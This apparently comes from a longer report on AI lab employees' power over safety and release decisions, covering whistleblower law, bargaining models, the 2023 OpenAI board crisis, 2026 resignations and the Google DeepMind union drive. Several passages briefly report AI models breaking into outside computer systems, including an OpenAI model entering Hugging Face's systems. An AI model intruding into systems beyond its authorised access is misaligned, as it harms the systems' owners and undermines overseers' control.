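In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protection mostly covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that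 worried them were not yet regulated.

Lawmakers have since filled part of this gap, though the protection depends on where people work and what they do.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's general whistleblower law; the RAISE Act adds duties for AI developers from January 2027 | The Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 |
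| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and many independent contractors | Workers, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | A suspected breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the AI Act |
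| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or certain colleagues who can investigate | A supervisor or a public body | The company, the authorities or, under certain conditions, the public |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A safety tester who sees such a risk can report it even if the company has broken no law, which is part of what the letter's signatories wanted. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

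An engineer on a product team might notice the same danger but not count as a covered employee. California's general labour law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected breach of the law, but a danger that breaks no law is a harder case. SB 53 also does not list journalists among the recipients of protected reports, so it would not protect the Anthropic and OpenAI employees who told a reporter about their fears in 2026. Staff who criticise their company publicly depend more on company promises, such as Anthropic's promise not to use non-disparagement clauses that would discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

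New York's legislators removed a whistleblower section from the RAISE Act before passing it in 2025, so employees there rely mainly on general whistleblower law. The act still gives them more to report, because it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

The European rules cover the widest range of people. Those covered can report directly to the authorities, and can go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But the rules do not cover Google DeepMind's staff in London, who depend on British whistleblower law.

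SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework they publish under the act, but Anthropic and OpenAI also keep their older, voluntary frameworks as separate documents. OpenAI refers readers of its legal framework to the voluntary one for details of how it decides on releases. An employee who thinks an executive skipped a step would therefore first have to work out whether that step was legally binding.

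### Why a right to report is not a right to decide

Suppose an OpenAI tester reports a failed folder test through every proper channel, and the Safety Advisory Group recommends holding the model back. Despite the recommendation, the chief executive accepts the remaining risk and approves the launch. The company has followed its decision process, so the tester may have no breach to report. Under the legal framework, OpenAI must not release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but its leadership also decides whether the risk is above that level.

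Even a valid report may come too late. If the launch is three days away, as in the workshop, the model could be on sale for weeks before the tester receives the first monthly update. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and an employee can sue over retaliation, but SB 53 gives neither the power to stop a release. The European Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market, but then a regulator would decide, after hearing from the employee and probably the company.

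Reporting rights can still change how managers behave. An executive who knows that 200 colleagues have read the full risk assessment, and that any of them could report a breach to the board, has a good reason to follow the procedure. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company takes a legal risk if it publishes a reassuring report that its testers know is wrong.

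These rights work best when the rules are specific. An engineer will find it very hard to prove that a company has breached a requirement to "take misalignment seriously". A breach is easy to recognise if the framework requires a repeat test before launch and written reasons from anyone who overrides the result. Engineers who help write a framework could therefore gain a lot by arguing for precise wording, even if they have no vote on releases. Management would still have to accept that wording and could later change it.

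### Management's case for the final say

A manager at an AI developer could defend the present arrangement on grounds of accountability and speed. If a release goes badly, the board, the courts and the public need to know who was responsible, which is harder when a large group shared the decision. The chief executive can lose the job over a bad release, while a staff committee might dissolve. There may also be no time to negotiate, since some risks develop quickly. OpenAI has a fast-track procedure for these, and a company that has just discovered a dangerous flaw needs somebody who can act that day.

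The law also puts its duties on the company. OpenAI's legal framework makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with the California act and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible in the EU. These companies would have to pay any fines, and their directors have legal duties they cannot hand over to a vote of engineers.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. Anthropic's stated reasons for removing material from its public reports include export controls, contracts, trade secrets, personal privacy and the danger that someone could use the information to cause harm. Because of that danger, a lab should not circulate a description of how a model helps to make a biological weapon to staff before a meeting.

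Finally, executives can see more of the company than any one team. A tester knows that a model failed, but may not know that the model already on sale fails more often, that another team has a fix ready, or that a hospital is waiting for a feature. Staff also disagree, so management would have to choose between them anyway.

These are serious arguments, but they support a smaller role for management than it has now. Accountability requires a named person who must answer for releasing a model, but that person could still need staff representatives to agree first. If the representatives refused, they would be responsible for a delay, which is usually easier to reverse than a harmful release. Emergencies are also a better reason to let someone stop a model quickly than to let someone release one quickly.

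The companies' own rules weaken the legal argument against sharing decisions. Anthropic's chief executive already needs approval in some cases from the board and from the Trust, which is not part of management. Management can therefore share a decision and still be legally responsible for it. A staff veto would raise other legal questions, especially about what staff representatives would owe to shareholders, but the company could write rules for this as it did for the Trust.

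Confidentiality is a reason to limit how many people see the details, but Anthropic already shares its complete reports with at least 200 employees, and a few staff representatives could come from that group. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees and a way to settle disputes. If outside organisations can work with confidential material under agreed rules, elected employees probably can too.

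The argument that management has a broader view is the hardest to answer because it is partly true. Testers can be wrong about the overall effect of a delay. Executives also see the revenue forecast and rival products' launch dates. But they are most likely to suffer if the company misses its targets, so they have a stronger interest in avoiding a delay. They could share the relevant facts with staff representatives and try to persuade them.

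Giving staff representatives a veto would also have a weakness, since they could block a useful product without bearing any of the loss. A company could keep the final say and still accept a duty to explain its decisions. OpenAI already records the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees ask for a summary of the group's recommendations. It could also require the chief executive to tell those employees in writing, before a launch, why leadership rejected a recommendation to wait.

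## How much bargaining power AI researchers have

Employees with no vote on a release can still put pressure on management. If enough engineers refuse to work on a model or leave for a rival, the company may lose more than it would by agreeing to their demand. Their power depends on how scarce their skills are, how easily they could get another job, and how much the company would lose without their work.

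Herbsleb (2021), in *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom*, offered the opinion that workers throughout the technology industry have power because they are scarce and valuable, while managers are generally too focused on profit to do anything that would reduce it. The scarcity is more extreme at AI labs. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition for the most sought-after researchers pushed their pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

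These researchers can also move easily. Luke Metz rejoined OpenAI early in 2026 after a period at the start-up Thinking Machines, and by August he had moved to Meta (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). In June, two of Google's best-known researchers left within a week of each other: Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on the Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for the protein-structure system AlphaFold (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some people then doubted whether the lab could stay at the front of AI development. Its models had already lost the top places on public leaderboards, so the departures may have been partly a symptom of its problems.

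### Researchers and metalworkers

A metalworker in the 1970s usually had little bargaining power alone, because the employer could find or train a replacement. Metalworkers gained power by stopping work together, since a factory without workers produces nothing and its losses grow every day they stay out. A union could organise the stoppage and call it off once the employer agreed to terms, but it had to respect legal limits on strikes, such as those in Denmark.

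An AI researcher is in almost the opposite position. One researcher can be hard to replace and may have an offer from a rival within days. But at most labs, researchers have no union or other organisation that can get them to commit to stopping work together, or negotiate the terms on which they all return.

The damage also takes longer to appear. If researchers stay home for a day, customers can keep using the models already on sale, as long as the people who run the service still come to work. The company suffers months later, when its next model is late or worse than a competitor's. The serious threat is therefore to quit, but a researcher can do that only once and then has no say in how the old employer tests its models.

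### When a cost-minded employer concedes

An employer that cares only about cost will concede when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that staff withhold their work if the employer refuses, L is the loss the company would then suffer, and C is the cost of conceding. Multiplying p by L gives the expected cost of refusing, or the average loss over many similar disputes. The employer compares it with the cost of agreeing.

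Suppose engineers want to postpone a launch to investigate a failed test, and the delay would cost $50 million (an invented figure).

| Who might withhold work | p | L | p × L | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 0.5 | $1 million | $0.5 million | $50 million | Management refuses |
| A large group | 0.2 | $400 million | $80 million | $50 million | Management concedes |
| The same group, once AI can do most of its work | 0.2 | $100 million | $20 million | $50 million | Management refuses |

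The single engineer would fail even if management were certain the engineer would resign, because the company could lose at most $1 million. The group succeeds even though it is less likely to act, and would have succeeded with any p above 12.5 percent. Once AI can do most of the work, the group needs a p above 50 percent.

The weakened group could also ask for less. If a shorter delay would cost only $10 million, the group would still win, because 20 exceeds 10. Engineers with modest power may get a better test or a few extra days but lose every argument about whether to release the model. The software engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed similarly had more success with cheap fixes than with concerns about whole products.

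For safety testers, L depends partly on the company's own rules. If management can launch without their results, a tester who stops work may even speed up the launch. If the safety framework requires the results before launch, management has to wait until somebody runs the tests. A precisely worded framework can therefore give testers bargaining power as well as grounds for a complaint.

In practice nobody knows p. Staff may exaggerate how ready they are to leave, and a signature on a petition is weaker evidence than a job offer from a rival. Management can lower p by paying people to stay or dismissing the organisers, and it can lower L by making sure no team is indispensable. It may also refuse a demand it could easily meet, because it expects another to follow.

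The condition's biggest omission is the possibility that managers share the concern. If executives expected the flawed model to cost the company $60 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and waiting cost $50 million, they would postpone the launch even if nobody threatened to leave. They might also think that releasing the model would be wrong however much waiting cost. This makes it difficult to interpret successes such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Disputes in which management initially refused are better evidence of staff power.

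### Project Maven

In 2018, about 4,000 people at Google petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with the company's AI. According to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*, Google did not renew the contract. It also published AI principles, including a pledge not to develop weapons, and created an AI ethics team.

The Next Web attributes the employees' success to the low cost of conceding, since Google made its money from advertising and the contract was worth only a few million dollars. If C had been $5 million and L $400 million, a 1.25 percent chance of staff withholding work would have been enough to justify conceding. The petition could therefore succeed without convincing executives that thousands of people would resign.

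The employees got Google to end one contract and make a public pledge, which staff could cite against other military projects for several years. But Google could withdraw the pledge without their agreement, and it did so in February 2025.

In 2026 more than 580 employees, including 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Google's chief executive to refuse a classified deal with the Pentagon. Google signed it anyway, and staff at Google DeepMind in Britain turned to a union. Google had far more to lose by conceding than it did in 2018. The Next Web values the market for classified AI work at tens of billions of dollars, and the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk for rejecting its terms.

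The condition fits both outcomes, but other things had changed too. Far fewer people signed the 2026 letter, and Google had become more willing to punish protest. In 2024 it fired 28 employees who had protested against Project Nimbus, a contract to supply cloud computing and AI to the Israeli government.

### OpenAI's staff threaten to leave

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Brockman resigned the same day. By 20 November, staff were threatening to quit unless the directors resigned, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, had signed their letter. Brockman later said that about 95 percent of employees had signed (*OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*).

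Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

This is the clearest case of AI staff forcing a decision on people who had opposed it. The Microsoft offer meant that employees could expect to go on working together under the same leaders, instead of each risking the loss of an income and ending up alone, so p rose for almost everyone at once. L was close to the value of the whole company, and the board could not realistically hire replacements.

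The staff, however, were demanding their chief executive's return, and their senior managers and the biggest investor, Microsoft, supported them. Engineers who wanted to delay a profitable model would be opposing many of the same people, and Microsoft would have little reason to offer them all jobs.

The episode may also have weakened a check on management, the board's power to reverse the chief executive's release decisions. Directors who remember 2023 know they could lose their seats if staff side with the chief executive.

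### Political donations and dismissals at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI employees challenged the company's president, Greg Brockman, over Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter AI regulation. Brockman and his wife had promised the fund $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

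Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* describes a tense meeting in May at which employees pressed the company's head of global affairs to clarify its links with the fund Leading the Future. On 1 June OpenAI published a post distancing itself from the fund. Fearn (2026) reported in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven employees gave more than $215,000 of their own money to a rival fund that supports tighter safety rules. By the end of September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped his plan to give Leading the Future the remaining $25 million.

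Employees told Curi they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting it. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI said its policies depended mainly on how fast its technology was advancing. Other people close to the AI companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a public backlash, so staff pressure was probably one cause among several.

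An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This suggests that the threat of departures influences executives. But dropping a donation is a small concession. Brockman gave up some political influence and kept $25 million, and OpenAI didn't have to delay a product.

On 1 October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three belonged to the safety team and had helped investigate how an OpenAI model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They published a letter responding to the allegations, and OpenAI answered with a public statement. We don't know whether their opinions influenced the decision. Colleagues may still have become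 more cautious, which would reduce p even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals.

### Resignations over safety in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research on training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had not properly absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues then publicly supported parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent.

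The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. The resignation quickly drew a great deal of attention to the issue, but it is much harder to find a decision at Anthropic that it changed. In November, Coxon told a Stanford audience that he felt he was "still shouting into the wind", as Grayson (2026) reported in *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown*.

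Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, so his departure probably did the company little harm, and once he had left he had no more work to withhold. Any further effect depended on other people. He urged researchers at the labs to consider calling for "different conditions", but Hubinger and the other colleague who endorsed his concerns were still working at Anthropic at the time.

Coxon also hadn't resigned over a particular decision that Anthropic could reverse. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the race would push it to do so later (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). By contrast, the hospital software engineer who told his manager to cancel a rushed update or fire him made a demand that management could meet the same day.

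Other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, though Mills notes that they left after years of work and had presumably received their shares. Collective action may have had more effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to a July letter from lab employees about the pace of development, though both companies were also investigating models that had broken into real computer systems.

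At Stanford, Coxon argued that the labs talk about slowing down only to keep their employees from leaving in a "mass exodus". If he is right, researchers have enough power to influence what executives say in public, but less power over what the executives do. He now thinks pressure on governments will achieve more than protest inside companies.

### Shares and visas

AI companies pay staff partly in shares, which employees receive in stages if they stay. At Anthropic an employee has to stay for six months to receive any, and Coxon left after four, so he received none. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could better afford to leave than someone whose only shares were in Anthropic.

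Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026 increased how much money employees could lose by leaving. Before the listing, Nolan reported that the company's valuation could approach $2 trillion. Suppose an engineer is waiting for shares worth $2 million at the offer price. If the price then rises by half, leaving would cost them $3 million.

A stock market listing can also make some employees more independent. Early employees who already own their shares can sell them, subject to any temporary restrictions, and may no longer need a salary. A listing therefore probably makes recent recruits more reluctant to leave and some of the longest-serving staff freer to go.

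Both groups lose money if a safety delay lowers the price of shares they still hold. That could affect what they ask for and how hard they push. Anthropic seems to have anticipated the problem. In *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews*, Mills (2026) reports that one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. The question may deter some people who mainly want money, but applicants know which answer sounds better, and some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching.

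A work visa that depends on a job also weakens a researcher's threat to leave. The researcher can move to another lab that will sponsor them, so they have some bargaining power as long as rivals are hiring. Resigning without another job, as Coxon did, is much riskier for them. Companies may find it easier to ignore a threatened walkout if many of the people involved would have to leave the country.

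### What happens as AI does more of the work

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading labs and do a growing share of the research. If a team of programmers walked out, the company might replace much of the team's output with computing time, so L falls from $400 million to $100 million in the invented example.

The Next Web argues that researchers' bargaining power is temporary. Coxon has told students that technically minded people have about a year left to contribute at the labs before AI improves itself without them. His forecast could easily be wrong, but researchers who believe it have a reason to negotiate for lasting rights now instead of relying on their scarcity later.

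The remaining experts could also become harder to replace. Krzywdzinski (2026), in *What do software developers think about the automation of their work*, surveyed 1,731 developers in eleven countries and found that, as automation increases, the tasks left for people become less standardised, while the need for problem-solving and collaboration continues. A new hire can hardly take over work immediately when it follows no standard procedure. Faster coding does not remove every bottleneck either, since people may still have to check the code and decide what to release.

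Suppose AI does nearly all the work in the earlier example, but the whole programme would stall without 20 specialists. L is then $400 million again, and with a p of 0.2 management would concede the $50 million delay. Twenty people could also agree on a demand much more easily than several hundred. But management would know whom it depended on, and could pay them enough to stay or fill those jobs with people who were unlikely to object.

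Krzywdzinski surveyed software developers in general, not staff at frontier labs, and developers in highly automated workplaces were more worried about their job security. The argument that experts will become more valuable probably applies to a few people, while most of their colleagues lose bargaining power.

Safety testers might be among the exceptions, because a company has good reason not to rely only on an AI system to assess whether a similar system is safe. It might still use AI alone if human testing became the slowest part of a launch. A framework that required a named employee to approve the test results would preserve that person's bargaining power even if AI ran every test.

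## The union campaign at Google DeepMind

Some of Google DeepMind's London staff are trying to form a union, which researchers at most AI labs lack. In May 2026 they asked Google to recognise two trade unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Recognition means that an employer accepts, voluntarily or because the law requires it, that a union bargains for a defined group of staff. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, describes the campaign as a bid to form the world's first union at a frontier AI lab. But the campaign mainly targets Google's military customers, and British law would not oblige Google to bargain over them or over safety tests.

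### From a dropped pledge to a formal application

The two unions had already campaigned for recognition across Google's British offices. Unite the Union's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists familiar workplace complaints, including mass layoffs in 2023, repeated reorganisations, pay and disciplinary procedures.

The DeepMind campaign began with a different complaint. In February 2025 Google's parent company, Alphabet, dropped the pledge on weapons that Google had made after the Project Maven protests. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a WIRED report, traces the union drive to that decision. One employee recalled that "we really made a big deal about the principles" when they joined.

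Around the end of April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to Nolan, more than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the deal; The Next Web's count was slightly lower. The signers came from across the company, which has well over 100,000 employees, so the letter is a poor guide to opinion in DeepMind's London office.

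CWU members at DeepMind voted on whether to seek recognition, and 98 percent were in favour. Novara Media's *Google AI Workers in UK Vote to Unionise* (2026) dates the vote to April, but the union's own statement, Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), places it in May. Only people who had already joined the union took part, and as Nolan points out, there was no vote among employees in general. Several outlets, including Semafor in *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), wrongly reported that DeepMind's UK staff had voted to unionise. A large majority was to be expected among existing members, and 98 percent could mean 49 people out of 50 or 490 out of 500.

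The unions sent their request on 5 May. Google had ten working days to answer and refused in a letter dated 19 May, the last of those days if it received the request on 5 May. The refusal became public on 20 May. Google also offered talks through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could agree to extend. Without an extension, it would have ended in mid-June.

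The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had passed the matter to its personnel staff, who treated it as an "administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can require an employer to recognise a union. The organisers expected a ballot within months, and emailed all UK staff the same day to urge them to take part.

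### How a British union wins recognition

The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory Recognition*, a guide to applications received from 30 October 2026, sets out the procedure:

1. The union writes to the employer and names the group of staff it wants to represent, called the bargaining unit. The employer has ten working days to reply.
2. If the employer refuses but is willing to negotiate, the two sides have another 20 working days, or longer if they both agree.
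3. If they still disagree, the union applies to the committee. A panel of three checks that the union is independent, that the employer has at least 21 workers, and that at least 10 percent of the bargaining unit belong to the union. Unions that apply jointly must also show that they will cooperate.
4. The two sides try to agree on who belongs in the bargaining unit. If they can't, the panel decides, and it must give priority to a unit that is compatible with effective management.
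5. If most of the unit belong to the union, the committee normally orders recognition without a ballot. Otherwise staff vote in secret, and the union needs a majority of the votes cast.
6. The employer and the union agree on how they will bargain. If they can't, the panel sets a procedure, and a court can order either side to follow it.

Parliament recently made union recognition easier to win. Unions used to have to show that most of the bargaining unit would probably support recognition, and the earlier campaign at Google UK collected petition signatures to show this. To win a ballot, unions also needed support from 40 percent of the whole unit. Both requirements ended on 6 April 2026, according to the Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a month before the DeepMind request.

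Reports disagree about the size of the group. Nolan and Bot Mutiny give a figure of about 1,000 people, while Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, gives 1,200. The thresholds would be:

| | 1,000 staff | 1,200 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Union members needed for the application to go ahead | 100 | 120 |
| Union members needed for recognition without a ballot | 501 | 601 |
| Yes votes needed if half the staff vote | 251 | 301 |
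| Yes votes needed under the old 40 percent rule, at minimum | 400 | 480 |

Google has to determine how many people are in the proposed unit, because an employer must give the committee a list of them within five working days of being told about an application. The unions learn only how many people are on the list and what kinds of jobs they do.

Which jobs the union covers could matter more for safety than how many. According to Bot Mutiny, the unions want to represent staff in "product-focused roles". If that excluded the people who test models for dangerous abilities, a recognised union would not bargain for them. Disputes over which jobs to include are common enough that the committee has a separate stage for them. At the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, the union and the company that formally employs the British staff could not agree on whether to include managers. Wiki Workers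 United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) reports that the committee scheduled a hearing for 29 October to decide.

Steinhorn wrote on 1 December that DeepMind staff would vote "soon", but gave no date. A ballot was likely but not certain, because the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) first had to accept the application and settle the bargaining unit. The CAC's *2025/26 Annual Report* (2026) shows that most applications get past the first stage. If every later stage took its full standard time without extensions, staff would vote by about late February 2027.

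The recognition process could take much longer. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) records that the CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and that the committee declared in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to it. A union that loses a ballot must wait three years before applying again for substantially the same group. The same wait applies once the committee has accepted an application, even if the union later withdraws it. The two unions in the DeepMind case had an application concerning Google UK before the committee in 2025, which could complicate the case, but only if the committee accepted that application and it covered substantially the same people.

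Once the committee accepts an application, the unions can ask for access to staff at work. Neither side may threaten people, dismiss them or offer them money to influence the result. An employer that ignores an order to remedy such a breach can lose the case without a vote.

### The demands and what they have to do with safety

The organisers want Google to stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries. They also want it to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects they find morally wrong. One DeepMind researcher suggested to Nolan that staff might also gain a seat in the company's ethics or deployment reviews, or on Alphabet's board.

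| Demand | Which decision it would affect | Does it concern a safety practice? |
|---|---|---|
| End sales to the US and Israeli militaries | None of the three; it concerns who may use a model | No |
| Restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance | What standard applies, though to a model's use rather than its test results | Only if somebody checks projects against the pledge |
| Create an independent ethics body | The standard or what follows a failure, depending on its powers | Yes, if it reviews models as well as contracts |
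| Let individuals refuse projects | Who carries out the work | Indirectly |
| Give staff a seat in deployment reviews (one researcher's idea) | What follows if a model fails | Yes |

None of the union's demands concern how staff test models. This isn't surprising, because testing is where engineers already have most of their influence, and the campaign began over contracts.

An independent ethics body could matter a great deal for safety if it could block a release. If it could only advise, it would be another form of consultation. Even a powerful body might not give staff any authority, because "independent" could mean that outsiders run it. The organisers would have to ask for seats on it or the right to choose some of its members.

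The right to refuse would protect individual employees, but Google could still give the work to someone willing to do it. The right would help safety testers only if it covered specific tasks as well as whole projects. For example, a tester might want to refuse to sign a report that left out a failed test.

Military use and safety practices overlap. Sofia Liguori, a physicist who left DeepMind after taking part in the union campaign, told Steinhorn that DeepMind's military contracts did not require enough human oversight of automated decisions to kill. Her concern is partly about how people would catch a model's mistakes, which is a safety question with any customer. Even if a union failed to end the contracts, it could ask for a rule that a person must approve every decision to kill.

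### What Google would have to bargain over

If the unions win, Google must bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides bargain over other subjects only if both agree. When the committee imposes a bargaining procedure, the employer must also consult the union about training. The Swedish law of 1977 went much further by making employers negotiate before any major change in production.

Suppose Google wanted to cut the testing of a new Gemini model from three weeks to one. The union could bargain over the testers' hours and overtime pay that week, but Google would not have to discuss whether one week was long enough. The union would also have no right to negotiate over a decision to release the model after it failed a test.

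Bargaining over pay could still affect safety decisions indirectly. If staff or managers receive a bonus for launching on time, the union could try to replace it with one that doesn't depend on the launch date. Fewer people would then lose money when a failed test caused a delay. The duty to consult on training might let the union ask for courses on reporting safety problems, but Google could refuse.

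Employees told Steinhorn that management now argues that staff cannot use bargaining to decide which contracts or technologies they work on. Google is right that the law does not require it to bargain over these matters. Unite the Union's earlier *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* called for bargaining only on pay, hours and holidays. But the recognition rules allow Google to agree to discuss more. It could promise to show union representatives the safety case for a new model before its Launch Review forum meets, or to give written reasons when it goes ahead against a tester's advice.

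The unions would need some way to persuade the company. Middle East Eye's *Google DeepMind staff unionise over Israel and US military ties* reports that staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would stop work. Nolan adds that these strikes could affect core products such as the Gemini assistant. A union could make the threat of a strike more credible.

Staff disagree about how strong their position is. Employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry had weakened them since 2018. Steinhorn's sources thought that researchers in London were hard to replace and that management was very worried about losing them. Both could be true, since a company may be able to spare many engineers and still depend on a few hundred specialists.

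Publicity has already won one concession that matters for safety. When Liguori resigned, she made public a contract clause that banned DeepMind researchers for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend existing contracts. A researcher bound by such a clause would take a legal risk by publicly criticising a release, so removing it would help safety testers as well as opponents of military work. The concession didn't require a recognised union, though Liguori had belonged to the campaign.

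If Google recognised the union, British regulations of 1977 would also let the union appoint workplace safety representatives without Google's agreement. The representatives could investigate hazards and inspect the workplace, and Google would have to consult them about employees' health and safety. They could raise problems such as exhaustion before a launch, or the effect on testers of reading violent or abusive material for days. They would have no similar role when a model endangers its users, because the regulations protect people at work. The representatives might still show managers and staff how a formal system for raising hazards could work, and the union could propose a voluntary version for model risks.

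### Google's account and the staff who oppose a union

Google denies that it has ignored the organisers. Its spokesperson Tom Hewett said that the company had acted in good faith and "consistently listened to both those seeking to unionize and those opposed". In early November, Google also agreed to let a third union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices. The agreement followed a new law giving unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*), so it is only modest evidence of goodwill. It gives Prospect access to staff but does not oblige Google to bargain with the union.

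Google also defends the military work itself. In April another spokesperson, Jenn Crider, said the company was proud to support national security alongside other AI and cloud companies. She added that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The organisers want firmer limits, partly because Google decides what counts as appropriate oversight.

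Hewett did not say how many employees oppose the union or why. Some may support defence work, or worry that a strike would delay their research. Others might want a union for pay but not one that campaigns on foreign policy. Some could also object to the new voting rule, under which 301 people could secure a union that bargains for 1,200. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope more than half the office will vote, which would make the result harder to dismiss.

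The procedure gives opponents some protection. They can vote no, and union members who don't want the union to bargain for them can tell the committee without revealing their names to Google or the union. If a significant number did so, the committee would have to hold a ballot even if most of the staff were union members.

These disagreements would continue after the union won recognition. Someone who joined to stop a military contract might not care how long DeepMind spends testing Gemini, and a safety researcher might support the contract. If the union wanted a say in releases, its members would first have to decide what to ask for.

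### The Alphabet Workers Union

In the United States, employees and contractors at Google's parent company founded the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021. It accepts members from across the company without first winning a vote in a particular office. The union can campaign on any subject its members choose, including safety, but Google does not recognise it as a bargaining partner and has no duty to negotiate with it, even over pay.

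A recognised union in London would have a firmer legal position than the American union on a few subjects. On safety practices, it would depend on persuasion, publicity and the threat to withhold work, much as the American union does.

The London organisers hope that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in Britain will copy them. One organiser told Steinhorn that American AI workers seemed more concerned about AI's threat to humanity than about military contracts, and that this concern might be enough to start a union movement in the United States. A union founded on that concern would probably put release decisions much higher on its list of demands than the DeepMind campaign has.

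## Legal rights to stop work and to sit on company boards

Even if Google recognises the two unions, their members in London will have no right to stop a release. In Norway, an elected employee can immediately stop dangerous work without management's consent. Several European countries also let employees elect members of company boards. Both rights go further than the rights to information and negotiation that Scandinavian unions won in the 1970s.

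### How a Norwegian safety representative halts work

Norway's Working Environment Act, translated in Lovdata's *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc* (2005), requires every workplace to have a safety representative unless it has fewer than five staff and they agree on a different arrangement with the employer. According to *Safety Representative*, by the Norwegian Labour Inspection Authority (Arbeidstilsynet), employees choose the representative for a two-year term, either by majority vote or through the local unions under set rules. Nobody who manages the business for the employer can hold the post, and the employer cannot remove the representative. The employer must also pay for training, normally at least 40 hours, and allow enough working time for the role.

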